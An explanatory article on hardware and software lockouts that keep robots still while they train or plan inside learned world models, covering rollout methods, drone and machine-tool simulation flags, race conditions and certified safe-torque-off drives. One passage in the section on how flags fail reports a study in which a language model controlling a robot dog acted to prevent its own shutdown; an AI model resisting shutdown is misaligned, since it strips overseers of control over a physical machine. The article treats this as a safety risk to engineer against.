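# Hardware lockouts that keep robots still while they plan or learn offline

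## What a lockout is for, and how robots learn without moving

An actuation lockout is any means of stopping commands or energy from reaching a robot's actuators, the motors and other parts that produce movement. Factories have long used lockouts to protect people who reach into machines. Some robots now improve by practising in software, where a program predicts what would happen if the robot moved in a certain way and a learning algorithm adjusts the robot's behaviour to suit the prediction. A lockout is meant to keep the robot itself still during this practice.

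Here, rehearsal means any period in which a robot plans or trains on such predictions and should stay still. Rehearsal generates motor commands in the same format as the ones that move the robot, and far more of them than the robot will ever execute. If some of those commands reach the motors, the robot will move while people nearby think it is idle. Nobody will have chosen the movement, and the algorithm may have generated it only to predict how bad the outcome would be.

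### How learning in imagination works

Suppose a warehouse robot arm picks objects out of a bin of mixed goods by day, fumbling some of them, and is parked beside the bin at night. Its policy is the learned function that turns what the robot senses (camera images, joint angles) into motor commands. Its world model is a separate learned function that predicts what the robot will sense next if it takes a given action.

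The policy and the world model work in a loop. The policy receives a camera image saved during the day and returns a command. The world model receives the image and the command and returns a predicted image of the bin a moment later. That prediction goes back to the policy, which returns the next command, and the loop continues until the imagined gripper holds the object or drops it. "Imagined" is the field's term, and it means only that a program computed the outcome. The full sequence of imagined actions and predicted results is called a rollout. A computer can run a thousand such grasps overnight without moving the arm.

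In symbols, the policy is a distribution π(a | o) over actions a given an observation o, and the world model is a distribution p(next observation | history, action). *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how these models fail, uses a slightly wider definition. It allows the model to predict a compressed internal state instead of images, and also a reward, a safety cost or the end of the task. The idea of a world model is older than modern neural networks. *World Models* (2026), another survey, traces it to Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture, which mixed real experience with transitions generated by a learned model.

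Rollouts teach nothing until something scores them. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RISE*, give a clear recipe for a two-armed robot. Their software picks a recorded scene, and the policy proposes a short burst of H actions, known as a chunk. A video model predicts the camera views that would follow. A value model V then rates each view for progress towards finishing the task, and the chunk's "advantage" is the average rating of the predicted views minus the rating of the starting view:

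A = (1/H) · [V(view 1) + … + V(view H)] − V(start)

In an invented example, the starting view scores 0.40 and four predicted views score 0.42, 0.48, 0.54 and 0.60. The predicted views average 0.51, which is 0.11 above the starting score, so the chunk has an advantage of +0.11. The policy trains on many chunks labelled with their advantages. On the real robot, the software then prompts the policy for a chunk with the best label.

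The world model is the weak point, because each prediction builds on the one before and errors accumulate. Yang and colleagues limit this by chaining at most two chunks from any recorded scene. Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work*, use 100-step rollouts and penalize uncertain predictions. Their world model for walking robots makes five predictions in parallel, and the variance among them, u, measures its uncertainty. The policy trains on the reward minus λu, where λ sets the weight of the penalty, so it gets little reward for movements whose outcomes are highly uncertain.

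Li and colleagues' settings also show why learning without moving is useful. Each training iteration runs 4,096 imagined robots for 100 steps of 0.02 seconds, or about 2.3 hours of imagined walking. Training is limited to 2,500 iterations, or roughly 237 days of imagined walking, and runs on one desktop graphics card. By comparison, they collected about an hour of real-robot data for the project.

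A policy's commands may not show whether a movement is imagined or real, which matters a good deal for lockouts. *Rollback* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a world model that predicts the robot's joint positions as well as its camera views, so the policy receives the same kinds of input in imagination as on the real robot. This is good for learning, but it also means that the policy doesn't need any input marking a situation as imaginary, and its output has no such mark either. In the pseudocode for the robot planner in *World Action Planner* (Zhang, Huang and Du, 2026), whether a movement is imagined or made depends on which function receives the command. Candidate actions go to a function named WM, for the world model, and the chosen action then goes to a function named env.Step, which carries it out.

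### Training while parked, training while working, planning while moving

Whether a lockout helps depends on what the robot has to do while the rollouts run.

A full lockout suits offline training, when the robot is parked. Yang and colleagues' robot sorts bricks from a moving conveyor, packs a backpack and closes boxes. They trained its world model on 16 data-centre graphics processors for about seven days, then fitted it to the specific tasks on eight processors for about three more. The policy then improved inside the world model with no physical interaction, so a lockout could cut motor torque for that whole stage without affecting the training. Once training ended, the policy ran the arms without the world model.

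The training need not run on the robot's own computer. Yang and colleagues used server hardware. In *Cognitively-Grounded On-Device Runtime Learning for Ground Robots in Unknown Physical Environments*, Cai, Mao and Lebiere (2026) write that current frameworks "typically rely on cloud-edge computing architectures", meaning remote data centres and nearby servers. They give no count and were introducing an alternative, so the remark is a description of the field rather than a measurement.

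An onboard computer may not have enough memory even to run a robot's models, and training them usually needs more. In *Offload or Overload*, Pohland, Foukas and colleagues (2026) tried to run the models that a mobile robot with an arm needs. The full set did not fit on an onboard computer with 32 gigabytes of memory, and a larger onboard computer drained the battery up to 160 percent faster. Keeping the robot on its charger would solve the battery problem but would not add memory. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, describes onboard computers as fit for "reflex-scale competence".

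Small policies can be trained on board. Cai and colleagues do this with an embedded computer carried by a four-legged robot in a forest, but their robot learns from real steps while it walks, without a world model. A robot that sits in its dock and trains on rollouts with its own processor is therefore technically plausible, at least for small models, but probably uncommon today.

A lockout's role depends on where the robot's policy is trained. If a distant server trains the policy and has no channel for sending commands to the robot, an imagined action cannot reach the motors, and the lockout is a second barrier. If the same computer rehearses actions and drives the arm, the lockout may be the only barrier outside the software. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a setup between these two, in which 96 robots work while remote servers both retrain their shared policy and compute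 their actions. That system learns from real attempts rather than imagined ones, but it shows that a cloud server that trains a policy may also be able to move the robot.

A full lockout is impossible when training runs in the background while the robot works. Luo and colleagues ran a two-armed robot that pulled blocks from a wooden tower, tossed balls into a bucket and played tabletop curling. Meanwhile, 40 graphics processors in the cloud used the world model to simulate other actions from earlier moments in its attempts, and eight more retrained the policy on the results. The robot has to keep moving because its new attempts correct the world model. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes an earlier physical-robot system, DayDreamer, that also updated its world model and policy while collecting new experience.

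In Luo and colleagues' design, the imagined actions stay in the cloud, where the processors that run the search send them, with quality labels, to the processors that train the policy. New policies go to a server beside the robot, which switches to the latest version only when the current attempt ends. *SOP* (2026) describes a fleet that learns from real attempts and human corrections. It uses the same rule, and new versions arrive within seconds to tens of seconds. The pause between attempts would be a natural time for a brief lockout while the new version loads, but the lockout would not cover the learning, which continues throughout.

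Decision-time planning runs rollouts between one real action and the next, while the motors are live. In Zhang and colleagues' planner, a vision-language model (a network that handles both images and text) proposes a movement, and the world model predicts the result. The vision-language model checks that prediction for problems, such as a gripper about to hit the rim of a basket, and corrects the goal. The planner then compares neighbouring versions of the movement, executes the best and starts again. *Agentic Robotics* (2026) describes the more traditional form, model-predictive control, in which the robot executes only the first part of a planned sequence before planning again from new observations.

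*WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer* (2026) reports pauses of about 1.2 to 1.7 seconds per plan, depending on how far ahead the model looks, and *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* (2026) reports 1.2 seconds on a small six-joint arm. Cutting the torque during each pause would leave an arm unable to hold a mug in mid-air. It would also mean re-enabling the robot (ending a lockout so that commands can move it again) every few seconds, and each re-enabling could let a wrong command through.

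The rule "never carry out an imagined action" also has a more basic problem, which is that a planner's purpose is to carry out one of the actions it has imagined. People want it to execute only the action it chooses, and they want that action to be safe. That requires protections that work on a live robot, such as speed limits or a safety filter, which is a separate check that overrides a policy's command when it predicts harm. Cai and colleagues' robot has a similar safeguard. It carries out the learned action while its measured state stays within set limits. Outside those limits, a conventional controller with no learned parts takes over until the state is back in bounds.

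### From policy to motor

A command passes through several stages before anything turns, and a lockout can sit at any of them.

The policy usually outputs target positions. In Li and colleagues' work, it gives a target angle for each joint every 0.02 seconds, with 12 angles for a four-legged robot and 29 for a humanoid. Luo and colleagues' policy controls 16 quantities at 30 Hz, covering seven joints and a gripper on each side. The robot's low-level controller executes the chunks of commands it receives.

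The controller compares the target angle with the measured one and works out how hard the joint should push. A common textbook rule is

torque = k₁ × (target angle − measured angle) − k₂ × joint speed

where k₁ acts like the stiffness of a spring and k₂ like a damper. With k₁ at 50 newton-metres per radian, a joint at rest 0.1 radian from its target gets 5 newton-metres. The controller passes that figure to the drive, the power electronics that switch current into the motor's windings. The current produces the torque, and the torque moves the joint.

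| Where the block sits | What it stops | What can still move the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy output, where a software mode flag (a stored value that ordinary control software reads) sends commands to the world model instead of the arm | New commands from the policy | A wrong flag value, actions already waiting in a chunk, the controller pulling towards its last target |
| Link between policy and controller | Commands from that computer | The controller's last target, any other computer with access |
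| Controller output | New torque requests | A fault in the drive |
| Drive, through safe torque off (STO), a certified function that stops the power electronics from producing torque | Motor torque, whatever the software upstream requests | Gravity, springs, a person's push |
| Power supply to the drive, through a switch that opens | Energy from the supply | Charge left in the drive until it drains, then gravity, springs or a push |

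A block stops only faults that occur upstream of it. For example, a chunk of 30 actions at 30 Hz holds one second of motion, so if a flag silences the policy halfway through, half a second of movement stays in the queue unless something else clears it. A controller that receives no new target may well keep holding the arm at the old one, and will then resist if someone pushes the arm aside.

The main argument for hardware lockouts is that a block closer to the motor depends on fewer other components working correctly. Safe torque off (STO) works even if the policy, the flag or the network fails. Its drawback is that it removes all torque, whether the command was good or bad, including the torque that holds up a raised arm.

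### Two guarantees

People who ask whether a robot can rehearse safely may want assurance that it won't move while rehearsing, or that what it learns won't make it move dangerously afterwards.

A lockout can ensure only that the robot does not move during rehearsal, because it blocks commands from reaching the motors only while it is engaged. Training still changes the policy, so when someone re-enables the robot, it runs a different policy from the one it had the evening before. If that policy learned something dangerous overnight, the robot could now act on it, even though the lockout worked perfectly.

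Wang and colleagues note that a policy may stop consulting the world model once it is in service and still "retain regularities and biases learned from imagined experience". According to *Physical AI*, a prediction error in planning affects the choice of the next action, while in imagined learning it passes into the policy through its updates. In Luo and colleagues' tower of blocks, if the world model wrongly shows a block staying upright, the search can exploit the mistake and label the action a success. When Li and colleagues set the penalty for uncertainty too low, physical robots collided with things or failed to walk despite having earned high rewards in imagination.

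This can happen even when the world model is right about the task. Wang and colleagues point out that two situations can look the same for predicting reward but differ in a way that matters for safety. In the warehouse, a model that scores grasps by whether the object will leave the bin could predict that accurately and still contain no information about a hand resting on the bin's edge.

"Guarantee" also needs a definition, since no circuit or program works with certainty. Engineers use it to mean a stated failure rate under stated assumptions. For protective functions that run continuously, the usual measure is PFH, the average rate of dangerous failures per hour. For illustration, suppose each of 1,000 robots has a lockout with a PFH of one in ten million and rehearses for eight hours a night. The fleet accumulates about 2.9 million hours of rehearsal a year, so its owner should expect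 roughly 0.3 dangerous failures a year, or one every three and a half years. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on the consequences of a failure and who is nearby.

The assumptions matter as much as the number. For a lockout, they would include that the installer wired it as designed, staff test it on schedule, nobody has bypassed it, and the robot stays still without power. An engineer can list these assumptions and check most of them on site.

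For the assurance about behaviour after training, the list would have to describe the objects, people and situations the robot will meet, and it would need a failure rate. Trials alone will not supply that rate. *Learning from Fleet Experience* reports 120 trials per task for each policy it evaluated, a respectable number in robotics, but those trials measured success at the task, not danger. Even if 120 trials had passed without a dangerous event, the true rate could still be as high as 2.5 percent per trial, at the usual 95 percent confidence. Showing a rate of one in ten million per hour by the same method would take a single robot about 3,400 years of faultless running. Makers of safety circuits instead calculate the rate from the known failure rates of the components and how the circuit connects them. This calculation doesn't work for a trained policy, because its behaviour comes from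 up to billions of fitted numbers, which have no known failure rates, and from whatever is in front of the camera.

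## How software keeps a rehearsing robot still

Software can keep a robot still during rehearsal by discarding its motor commands or by sending them to a simulator. Makers of drones, machine tools and factory robots have offered functions like this for years, mostly so that people can test a program before running it for real. Nobody designed these functions for robots that train on a world model, but the problem is much the same because a controller issues complete, realistic commands to a machine that should not move.

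### The lockdown flag in a drone autopilot

PX4 is open-source autopilot software for drones. In its hardware-in-the-loop simulation (HITL or HIL), the autopilot's computer sits on a bench and runs its normal flight software while a simulator sends it simulated sensor readings. The autopilot responds with motor commands, and the simulator works out how an aircraft would react and sends new readings. According to PX4's *Hardware in the Loop Simulation (HITL)*, this tests most of the actual flight code on the real hardware.

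The autopilot's programs share a status message containing seven true-or-false values. One of them, "armed", means that the motors may run. Another, "lockdown", means that the software is forcing the actuators off, and PX4's *ActuatorArmed (UORB message)* lists an emergency or hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) simulation as possible reasons. Lockdown is a software mode flag, so it works only if the programs that drive the outputs act on it.

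Giving one flag two meanings has already caused trouble. In *Trying to get Hardware-in-the-Loop to work with a CrazyFlie 2.1*, a user of an older version of PX4 could not start a simulated flight because the autopilot reported that an emergency state called "flight termination" was active. The user traced this to code that appeared to treat lockdown as a reason to terminate the flight, and PX4's developers later removed that code. That failure was harmless, but a programmer who relaxes lockdown to make simulation more convenient could also weaken the emergency function.

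Some users remove the lockdown flag on purpose. In *Turn off lockdown in HIL?*, the forum user zfurman wanted a vehicle's real, slow-moving flaps to move during simulation, because a faulty flap could destroy the vehicle in flight. The user disabled every line of source code that set lockdown to true, but the flaps still did not move.

The cause was a second barrier, which zfurman complained was undocumented. In simulation, PX4 started a simulated output driver alongside the real one. PX4 sends motor commands to a driver by name, and the simulated driver had taken the name of the main output. The real driver was running under another name, so it received no commands, and it gave no warning. The user took more than a month to work this out.

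Others had different results. In the same thread, a user later reported that disabling a single line in version 1.11.1 made the real servos move. In *Enable pwm output in HIL?*, a user changed what appears to be the same line, but it had no effect. The forum user Gian tried a command to turn off lockdown and got a warning that the actuators were now live, but nothing moved.

These anecdotes come from people who chose to post, so they do not show how common such problems are. They do show that anyone who can edit the source can remove the flag, sometimes with one line, and that the flag's value did not determine whether the motors could move. In each case the machine unexpectedly stayed still when its user wanted motion, which is better than moving unexpectedly. But a user who cannot tell why a machine is still does not know what would make it move.

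PX4's newer design relies less on the flag. A setting called SYS_HITL selects the type of simulation, and PX4's *Hardware Simulation* describes a version in which the autopilot computes the physics itself. PX4's *SIH on Flight Controller Hardware* says that, for safety, this version does not start the real output driver automatically and assigns the simulated actuators through a separate group of settings to avoid using the real outputs. To move a real gripper, a user must type a command that starts the driver. The guide says to remove the propellers before controlling the throttle this way.

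A driver that isn't running cannot misread a flag, so this is an improvement. But the two barriers are not independent, because both depend on the vehicle being in simulation mode. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each barrier fails in one session out of 1,000. If the failures were independent, they would coincide once in a million sessions. If half of each barrier's failures came from a wrong mode setting, which removes both barriers, they would coincide about once in 2,000 sessions.

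ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, needs a special build of its software to simulate on real hardware. ArduPilot's *Simulation on Hardware* describes a setting, SIM_OH_MASK, whose binary digits determine which real outputs may move. The value 15, which is 1111 in binary, frees the first four outputs. If a drone's four motors are on those outputs, this setting determines whether they can spin during a simulation. The real and simulated aircraft also share their other settings, so the guide includes instructions to wipe and rewrite them when switching between the two.

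### Two reports of motors that turned

One PX4 user followed the hardware-in-the-loop (HITL) instructions using a real drone with its propellers removed, then commanded a takeoff. The ground station (the operator's monitoring program) showed the drone flying, but the simulated drone stayed still and the real motors turned.

The user had seen a message confirming that HITL was active, but other details suggest that it was not. They had chosen a generic quadrotor configuration instead of the special HITL one specified in PX4's guide. The instruments on the screen also moved when the user tilted the real drone by hand, although a HITL configuration doesn't start any real sensors. The autopilot was most likely in its normal flight mode and had never set lockdown. If so, the report is evidence that a fairly careful person can follow a procedure, see a confirmation and still have live motors, rather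 than evidence that lockdown fails once it is on.

The other report, *Unexpected Arming of Drone*, describes a problem unrelated to simulation. With the radio transmitter off, a user connected the battery and pressed the autopilot's arming button, and the propellers immediately spun very fast. The ground station showed the drone as disarmed throughout. The user saw this on two autopilots, running two versions of PX4. Both had a modified mixer (the table that converts steering commands into motor speeds) that passed each command channel straight to one motor.

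Someone replied that an old command from a separate onboard computer might have persisted, although that computer was disconnected during the tests. The thread doesn't establish the cause. Another possible explanation, which nobody in the thread tested, involves PX4's "prearmed" state, in which the safety is off but the motors are not armed. If the unusual mixer led the software to treat motors as flaps, a neutral command that would hold a flap at mid-travel could run a motor at half speed.

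Whatever the cause, the screen displayed a stored value, "disarmed", that didn't match what the motors were doing. A "rehearsing" light controlled by a software flag could be wrong in the same way. A light controlled by measured motor current or joint speed would be better evidence of whether the robot is still.

### Machine lock and the wrong move that follows it

Computer-controlled machine tools, such as mills and lathes, have a function called machine lock, which holds the axes still while a cutting program runs. The position display changes as if the axes were moving. GE Fanuc's *Operator's Manual* (2002) for its Series 16i and 18i controls covers machine lock in the chapter on test operation, and emergency stop, which interrupts the current to the motor, in the chapter on safety functions.

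Some operators use machine lock as a safety device anyway. Modern Machine Shop's *Potentially Dangerous Control Panel Functions* describes operators who turn it on before lunch so that the axes cannot move while they are away. This works as long as someone corrects the position display afterwards.

The problem is that the control updates the axis's recorded position even though the axis doesn't move. Suppose an axis is at 100 mm. With the lock on, the operator runs part of a program that commands a move to 250 mm, so the display reads 250. The operator then turns the lock off, and the next command is to go to 300 mm.

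The manuals and Modern Machine Shop describe different outcomes. In the magazine's account, the error persists, so a 5-inch jog made with the lock on leaves the program running 5 inches out of position. According to *Operation Panel Switch Functions*, from the manual for another control, starting automatic operation adds the difference between the displayed and true positions to the next movement.

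| What happens on the command "go to 300 mm" | Distance travelled | True position afterwards | Displayed position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody used the lock, so the axis really is at 250 mm | 50 mm | 300 mm | 300 mm |
| The control keeps the 150 mm error | 50 mm | 150 mm | 300 mm |
| The control adds the 150 mm to the next move | 200 mm | 300 mm | 300 mm |

If the control keeps the error, every later move ends in the wrong place until somebody corrects it. If it adds the difference to the next move, the axis ends in the right place but travels four times as far as the operator expects, so a clamp at 180 mm, well clear of the intended path, would be in the way.

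*Operation Panel Switch Functions* tells the operator to press RESET before starting, which makes the display match the machine again. GE Fanuc calls for a coordinate-setting command or a manual return to the reference position, a fixed point from which the machine measures. Both fixes depend on someone remembering to do them. Modern Machine Shop blames machine lock and a similar switch for "countless mishaps" but gives no figures. The mechanism is well documented, but how often it causes mishaps is unknown.

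Machine lock also leaves some parts of the machine free to move. According to the GE Fanuc manual, commands for the spindle, the tool changer and other auxiliary equipment still run unless the operator also turns on a separate auxiliary lock. When a locked program commands a return to the reference position, the GE Fanuc control does not move the tool there, but the control in the other manual applies the lock only as far as an intermediate point and ignores it for the rest of the move.

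The lock also may not take effect immediately. According to *Operation Switch Functions and Other Functions*, a change to the switch during automatic operation applies only after the current block, or program step, has finished. If that block is a 300 mm cut at 100 mm per minute, the wait could be up to three minutes.

A run with the lock on can also skip protections that would apply in a real run. GE Fanuc describes a control that checks before each movement that the end point lies outside any forbidden area. The control skips this check if the lock is on when the movement starts, so a program can run without errors under lock and still contain a move that the check would have stopped.

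A robot arm that measures its joint angles directly is unlikely to lose track of its position in this way, but its software keeps other records that could become wrong, such as whether the gripper is holding something or which step of a task comes next. If the warehouse arm's rehearsal wrote to the same records as its real work, the arm could start the morning with a false record of a box in its gripper and try to deliver it. Rehearsing on a copy of the records and deleting the copy afterwards prevents this.

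### Simulated drivers and mode switches on robots

Factory robots have similar functions. Yaskawa also calls its version machine lock. ABB's *Operating manual* (2021) describes "non motion execution", which runs a program without moving the robot, in manual or automatic mode. Inputs and outputs still work normally, so a glue valve or gripper connected to an output could operate, and the gripper could injure someone's fingers even though the arm is still.

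Research robots more often use a simulated driver. ROS, the Robot Operating System, is a widely used collection of open-source robot software, and its ros2_control framework connects controllers to hardware. ros2_control's *Mock Components* describes a driver that replaces the real one and returns each command as if the robot had carried it out perfectly. When only that driver is loaded, commands cannot reach the robot's physical joints.

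The choice of driver can still depend on a stored value. In an example from ros2_control's documentation, an if-else statement in the robot's description file selects either the simulated driver or one that exchanges commands and joint readings over named message channels. Separate channels can keep rehearsal and real work apart, because a program receives only the messages on the channels it listens to. If someone gives the simulator and the real arm the same channel name, both will receive commands meant only for the simulator.

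A single network address can determine whether a program moves a real Universal Robots arm or a simulated one. ROS's *Simulation* explains that the same driver can connect to a real arm or to the manufacturer's simulator, which is "equivalent from the driver's perspective". The user chooses between them by putting the address in the launch command. This is useful for testing because the software under test doesn't change, but it also means the driver may not reveal a mistyped address.

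Other products let the operator choose between simulation and real motion on a panel. Rainbow Robotics' *Teaching (Programming)* describes tablet software with a Simulation Mode and a Real Robot Mode, and the same play button runs the program in either. The xArm manual page *Real Robot/ Simulation Robot* describes two similar modes and says an arm can be in only one at a time, but an operator can still forget which mode is on.

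SEW-Eurodrive's *Simulation* describes the most careful design among these products. An input signal switches the robot's axes to simulated drives. Before anyone switches between real and simulated axes, in either direction, the robot must have no enable signal, and every inverter (the electronics that power a motor) must be in emergency stop and report standstill. These conditions keep the robot still during the switch, which is the riskiest moment because the same commands begin to act on different axes.

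A bystander can't see any of these settings, so an arm in simulation mode looks the same as one waiting for a signal to move. According to FANUC's robot controller manual, users should regard a stationary robot as still in motion because it may be waiting for a signal.

### How a flag fails

In the simplest design, the program checks a flag before sending each command. If the flag says the robot is rehearsing, the command goes to the world model; otherwise it goes to the motors, so any missing or garbled value moves the robot. A better version sends commands to the motors only when the value is exactly "live" and discards them in every other case. This version can still fail in at least six ways.

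Somebody can set a wrong value by selecting the wrong configuration, typing the wrong address or freeing the wrong outputs. The software follows the setting, so no error message appears. This probably happened to the PX4 user whose motors turned. NORAD, the North American air-defence command, had a related failure when test data reached its live warning system.

A program that reads the flag only once, at startup, may act on an outdated value. PX4's instructions for on-board simulation are to change the setting and reboot. Until the reboot, the running software may still be using the old setting. On a network, a message announcing the start of rehearsal can also get lost. One defence is to repeat the permission to move many times a second and block all commands if the latest permission is more than, say, a tenth of a second old.

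A race between two software tasks can make a rehearsing robot move. Suppose one task reads the flag as "live" and is about to send a command. Before it does, another task sets the flag to "rehearsing" and writes an imagined command into the same memory. The first task then sends the imagined command. Both tasks followed their instructions, but the timing was wrong. Races of this kind contributed to the radiation overdoses from the Therac-25, a cancer-treatment machine.

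Testing is a poor way to find a race. If the task runs every 2 milliseconds and the gap between reading the mode and sending the command is 20 microseconds, about 1 percent of mode switches made at random moments will fall in the gap. A tester who switches the mode 50 times has a 60 percent chance of missing the gap every time. In a fleet of 1,000 robots that each switch once a night, about ten switches a night would fall in it. Programmers can prevent the race by making the check and the sending a single uninterruptible step, or by keeping imagined and real commands in separate memory.

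A lockout flag has no effect on commands from programs that never check it. Machine lock doesn't cover the spindle, and ABB's function leaves the outputs working. On a research robot, the uncovered path might be a calibration tool, a second computer or a routine that sends the arm to its home position. Any of these can move the arm even when the flag is correct and up to date. Finding such paths requires tracing back from the motors through everything that can command them, because searching the code for the flag finds only the programs that read it.

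Ending the lockout may set off a command left over from rehearsal. The GE Fanuc control reads and decodes the next program block while the current one runs, so that it can start without delay, and a policy's chunks can wait in a queue in the same way. A leftover target can be as bad as a leftover chunk. With the stiffness of 50 newton-metres per radian used earlier, an imagined target 0.8 radian from the arm's true position would produce 40 newton-metres as soon as the lockout ended. Before re-enabling the robot, the software should empty every queue and set each joint's target to its measured angle.

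A lockout flag is ordinary data, so any program with permission to change it, including the robot's own controller, can end the lockout. In Palisade Research's *Technical Report*, a language model controlling a robot dog acted to prevent its own shutdown after seeing a person press the shutdown button in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones. A policy that outputs only joint angles cannot do this. The risk is greater when a language model can write files or run commands, and greater still if the same system manages its own training.

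A script that restarts a crashed program with default settings can also clear the flag by accident. The remedy is to set the mode somewhere the controller can't change it. Universal Robots' *Operational Mode* describes a similar arrangement for switching between automatic and manual modes. Users normally change the mode on the handheld panel or through a software server, but if someone fits an external selector, neither of those can change it.

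### The best case for software

Most of these failures can happen only when one computer handles both imagined and real commands. Software separation is much stronger when training runs on a different computer that has no cable or network route to the arm and no password for it. The flags on that computer then can't affect the arm, and a race condition can't deliver an imagined command to it because the two computers share no memory.

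The training computer still needs recordings from the robot, and a one-way link can supply them. In one common design, an optical fibre has only a transmitter at the robot's end and only a receiver at the other. Camera images can reach the training computer, but no signal can return through that fibre, whatever software either machine is running.

Someone eventually has to open another route to send the new policy back to the robot. They can keep this route closed throughout rehearsal, then use it to transfer a single file, checking that it is the one they approved. This works for a robot that trains overnight, but not for a fleet that receives a new policy every few seconds, because the return route would almost always be in use.

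A robot with a single computer can use isolation instead. The kernel, the core of an operating system, controls which programs can use which memory and devices. If the rehearsal program has no permission to use the motor connection, the kernel will block its attempts. An ordinary kernel has millions of lines of code, and a mistake in any of them could defeat this isolation. seL4, a kernel of around 10,000 lines, has a computer-checked mathematical proof that its code matches its specification. Further proofs cover isolation, including that a program cannot change memory without permission.

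A proof like this is stronger evidence than any amount of testing, because it covers every sequence of events that its model allows, including races nobody thought of. It also depends on assumptions, and several of them matter for rehearsal:

- The processor behaves as the proof's model describes.
- Whoever set up the system gave the rehearsal program no permission that leads to the motors, directly or through another program.
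- Devices that can write to memory without going through the processor are under control. Graphics processors often work this way, and they are what a robot would normally use to run its rollouts.
- The program that does have permission to move the arm is itself correct. If it accepts targets from the rehearsal program through an approved channel, the isolation can hold perfectly while the arm moves.

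Unlike cutting power, good software separation lets an arm rehearse while holding a mug and a legged robot rehearse while standing. Software can also block an imagined command and pass a real one a few milliseconds later, so it is the only practical kind of separation for decision-time planning.

The drawback is that the motors stay live. Separate computers and verified kernels keep imagined commands away from the arm, but they don't protect against a fault in the motor controller or the drive, or against an unrelated command from the robot's own computer. A proof also can't provide a PFH, because it covers design errors and not how often a memory chip or processor will fail. An engineer can get that figure by running the separation software on a certified safety controller, which has known failure rates and whose maker has followed strict rules for its software. Safe torque off offers similar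 assurance, and it works even if nobody has found every path that a command could take.

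## How certified torque-off circuits work and how often they fail

Software separation leaves a robot's motors live. Safe torque off (STO) acts inside the drive and blocks the signals the drive needs to produce torque. The robot's computer and cameras can stay on, so the robot can keep rehearsing. *Adjustable speed electrical power drive systems* (2007), an International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standard since replaced by a 2016 edition, formally defines STO.

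### How a drive turns a motor

A typical robot joint has a motor with three windings around a rotor that carries permanent magnets. The drive creates a rotating magnetic field, and the rotor follows it. The drive's internal supply is direct current, which cannot produce a rotating field by itself, so an inverter uses six transistors to convert it to alternating current. Each of the motor's three wires has two transistors, an upper one that connects it to the positive side of the supply and a lower one that connects it to the negative side.

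The transistors switch thousands of times a second. Each wire's average voltage depends on how much of the time its upper transistor is on, so with a 48-volt supply, 75 percent gives 36 volts and 37.5 percent gives 18. Suppose the three wires are at 36, 18 and 18 volts. Current flows in through the first wire and out through the other two, producing a magnetic field. A third of a cycle later, the second wire is at 36 volts and the others are at 18, and in a motor with one pair of magnetic poles, the field has turned by 120 degrees. To keep the shaft turning, the drive has to keep changing the timing of all six transistors.

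A processor in the drive works out this timing and sends the pulses to the transistors through optocouplers, which pass a signal across an insulating gap as light. Control Techniques' *Safe Torque Off*, a drive manufacturer's guide, explains that this arrangement is good for safety because a transistor that fails, whether it sticks on or off, cannot make the field rotate. Rotation takes a precise, constantly changing pattern of pulses, which a broken component won't produce by chance.

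A motor connected straight to the three-phase mains has no such protection. The mains supply already produces a rotating field, so only the open contacts of a switch keep the motor still.

### Two channels and a latch

While a robot works, a 24-volt signal at the drive's STO input permits torque. The lockout takes the signal away, so a cut wire or a dead power supply also stops the motor. SEW-Eurodrive's *STO safety concept* describes a common design with two channels:

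1. A safety controller or safety relay outside the drive switches off the 24-volt signal.
2. Two channels inside the drive interrupt the pulses on their way to the transistors.
3. The transistors stay off, the current in the windings dies away and the torque disappears. For one of its industrial drives, ABB gives a typical response time of 2 milliseconds and a maximum of 25.

Either channel can stop the pulses on its own, so the function still works if one fails. But if nobody notices the failure, the drive can keep running on a single channel until that fails too. The drive's diagnostics therefore compare the channels. ABB's drive trips if they disagree for more than 200 milliseconds, a limit that allows for the two signals changing at slightly different moments.

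After the two channels disagree, SEW-Eurodrive's drive keeps the pulses blocked until someone switches the 24-volt supply or the input signals off and on again. This latch exists because a fault can become undetectable once the lockout ends. If one channel sticks in the "torque permitted" state, the channels disagree during the lockout but agree again afterward. Without the latch, the drive would resume work with only one good channel and no sign of the fault.

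The protection a latch provides depends on how it is cleared. SEW-Eurodrive's *Requirements for the operation of the STO safety sub-function* calls for a complete test after a latch is reset, and for replacement or service if the fault returns. A script that restarts the robot's drives after any fault would skip that test. In the version of SEW-Eurodrive's *STO safety concept* for drives with a safety option card, the drive also accepts an acknowledgement through a safe input or a safety network.

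SEW-Eurodrive notes that the diagnostics are limited while the STO input stays permanently on or off. Users must therefore switch it at least every 12 months or every 3 months, depending on the reliability they need. A robot that is locked out every night to rehearse switches the input twice a day in normal use, but one that stays locked out through a six-month project would miss the 3-month interval unless someone scheduled a test.

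In Control Techniques' basic design, which doesn't use the comparison, the signal at the STO input powers the optocouplers' lights. Without that signal, the lights cannot flash, whatever pulses the processor generates. The company states that no single component failure inside the drive can then enable the motor. A damaged wire outside the drive still can if it touches a 24-volt supply, so the guide recommends shielded or separate wiring, a second means of cutting power, or a version with two inputs.

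### Firmware, and what a certificate adds

"Hardware lockout" is a loose name, because many certified devices contain firmware, the software built into a device. Control Techniques writes that its STO function uses no firmware. In *STO (Safe Torque Off)*, Kollmorgen classes its circuit as type A, which means engineers know all the ways its parts can fail. ABB classes its STO function as type B, the category for parts such as microprocessors, which are too complex for engineers to know every way they can fail.

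Some newer drives depend on software to receive the STO command. The drive described in Lenze's *i750 Advanced Safety* receives it over a safety network instead of through dedicated terminals. Rockwell Automation's *New Networked Safe Torque Off Option Module Helps Simplify Machine Design* describes a module that lets safety functions share a network with ordinary control.

Unlike the software mode flag, safety networks number and time their messages and add a checksum. If no valid message arrives in time, the drive removes the torque.

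Certification means an independent body has examined the design and the evidence for it. The IEC standard requires a written safety specification, an analysis of failures, controlled software development, testing and a procedure for later changes. Control Techniques tested its STO function with electrostatic discharges of up to 15,000 volts and had an outside body verify its failure figures. Few research robots have comparable evidence for a software lockout that works by reading a flag.

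The IEC standard behind the certificate excludes security and the validity of commands sent to the drive. Once someone releases STO, a certified drive will carry out an imagined command as accurately as a real one. The certificate also covers only the drive, while the full lockout includes a switch or controller and the wiring that connects it to the drive. The robot's builder has to show that the combination is reliable enough.

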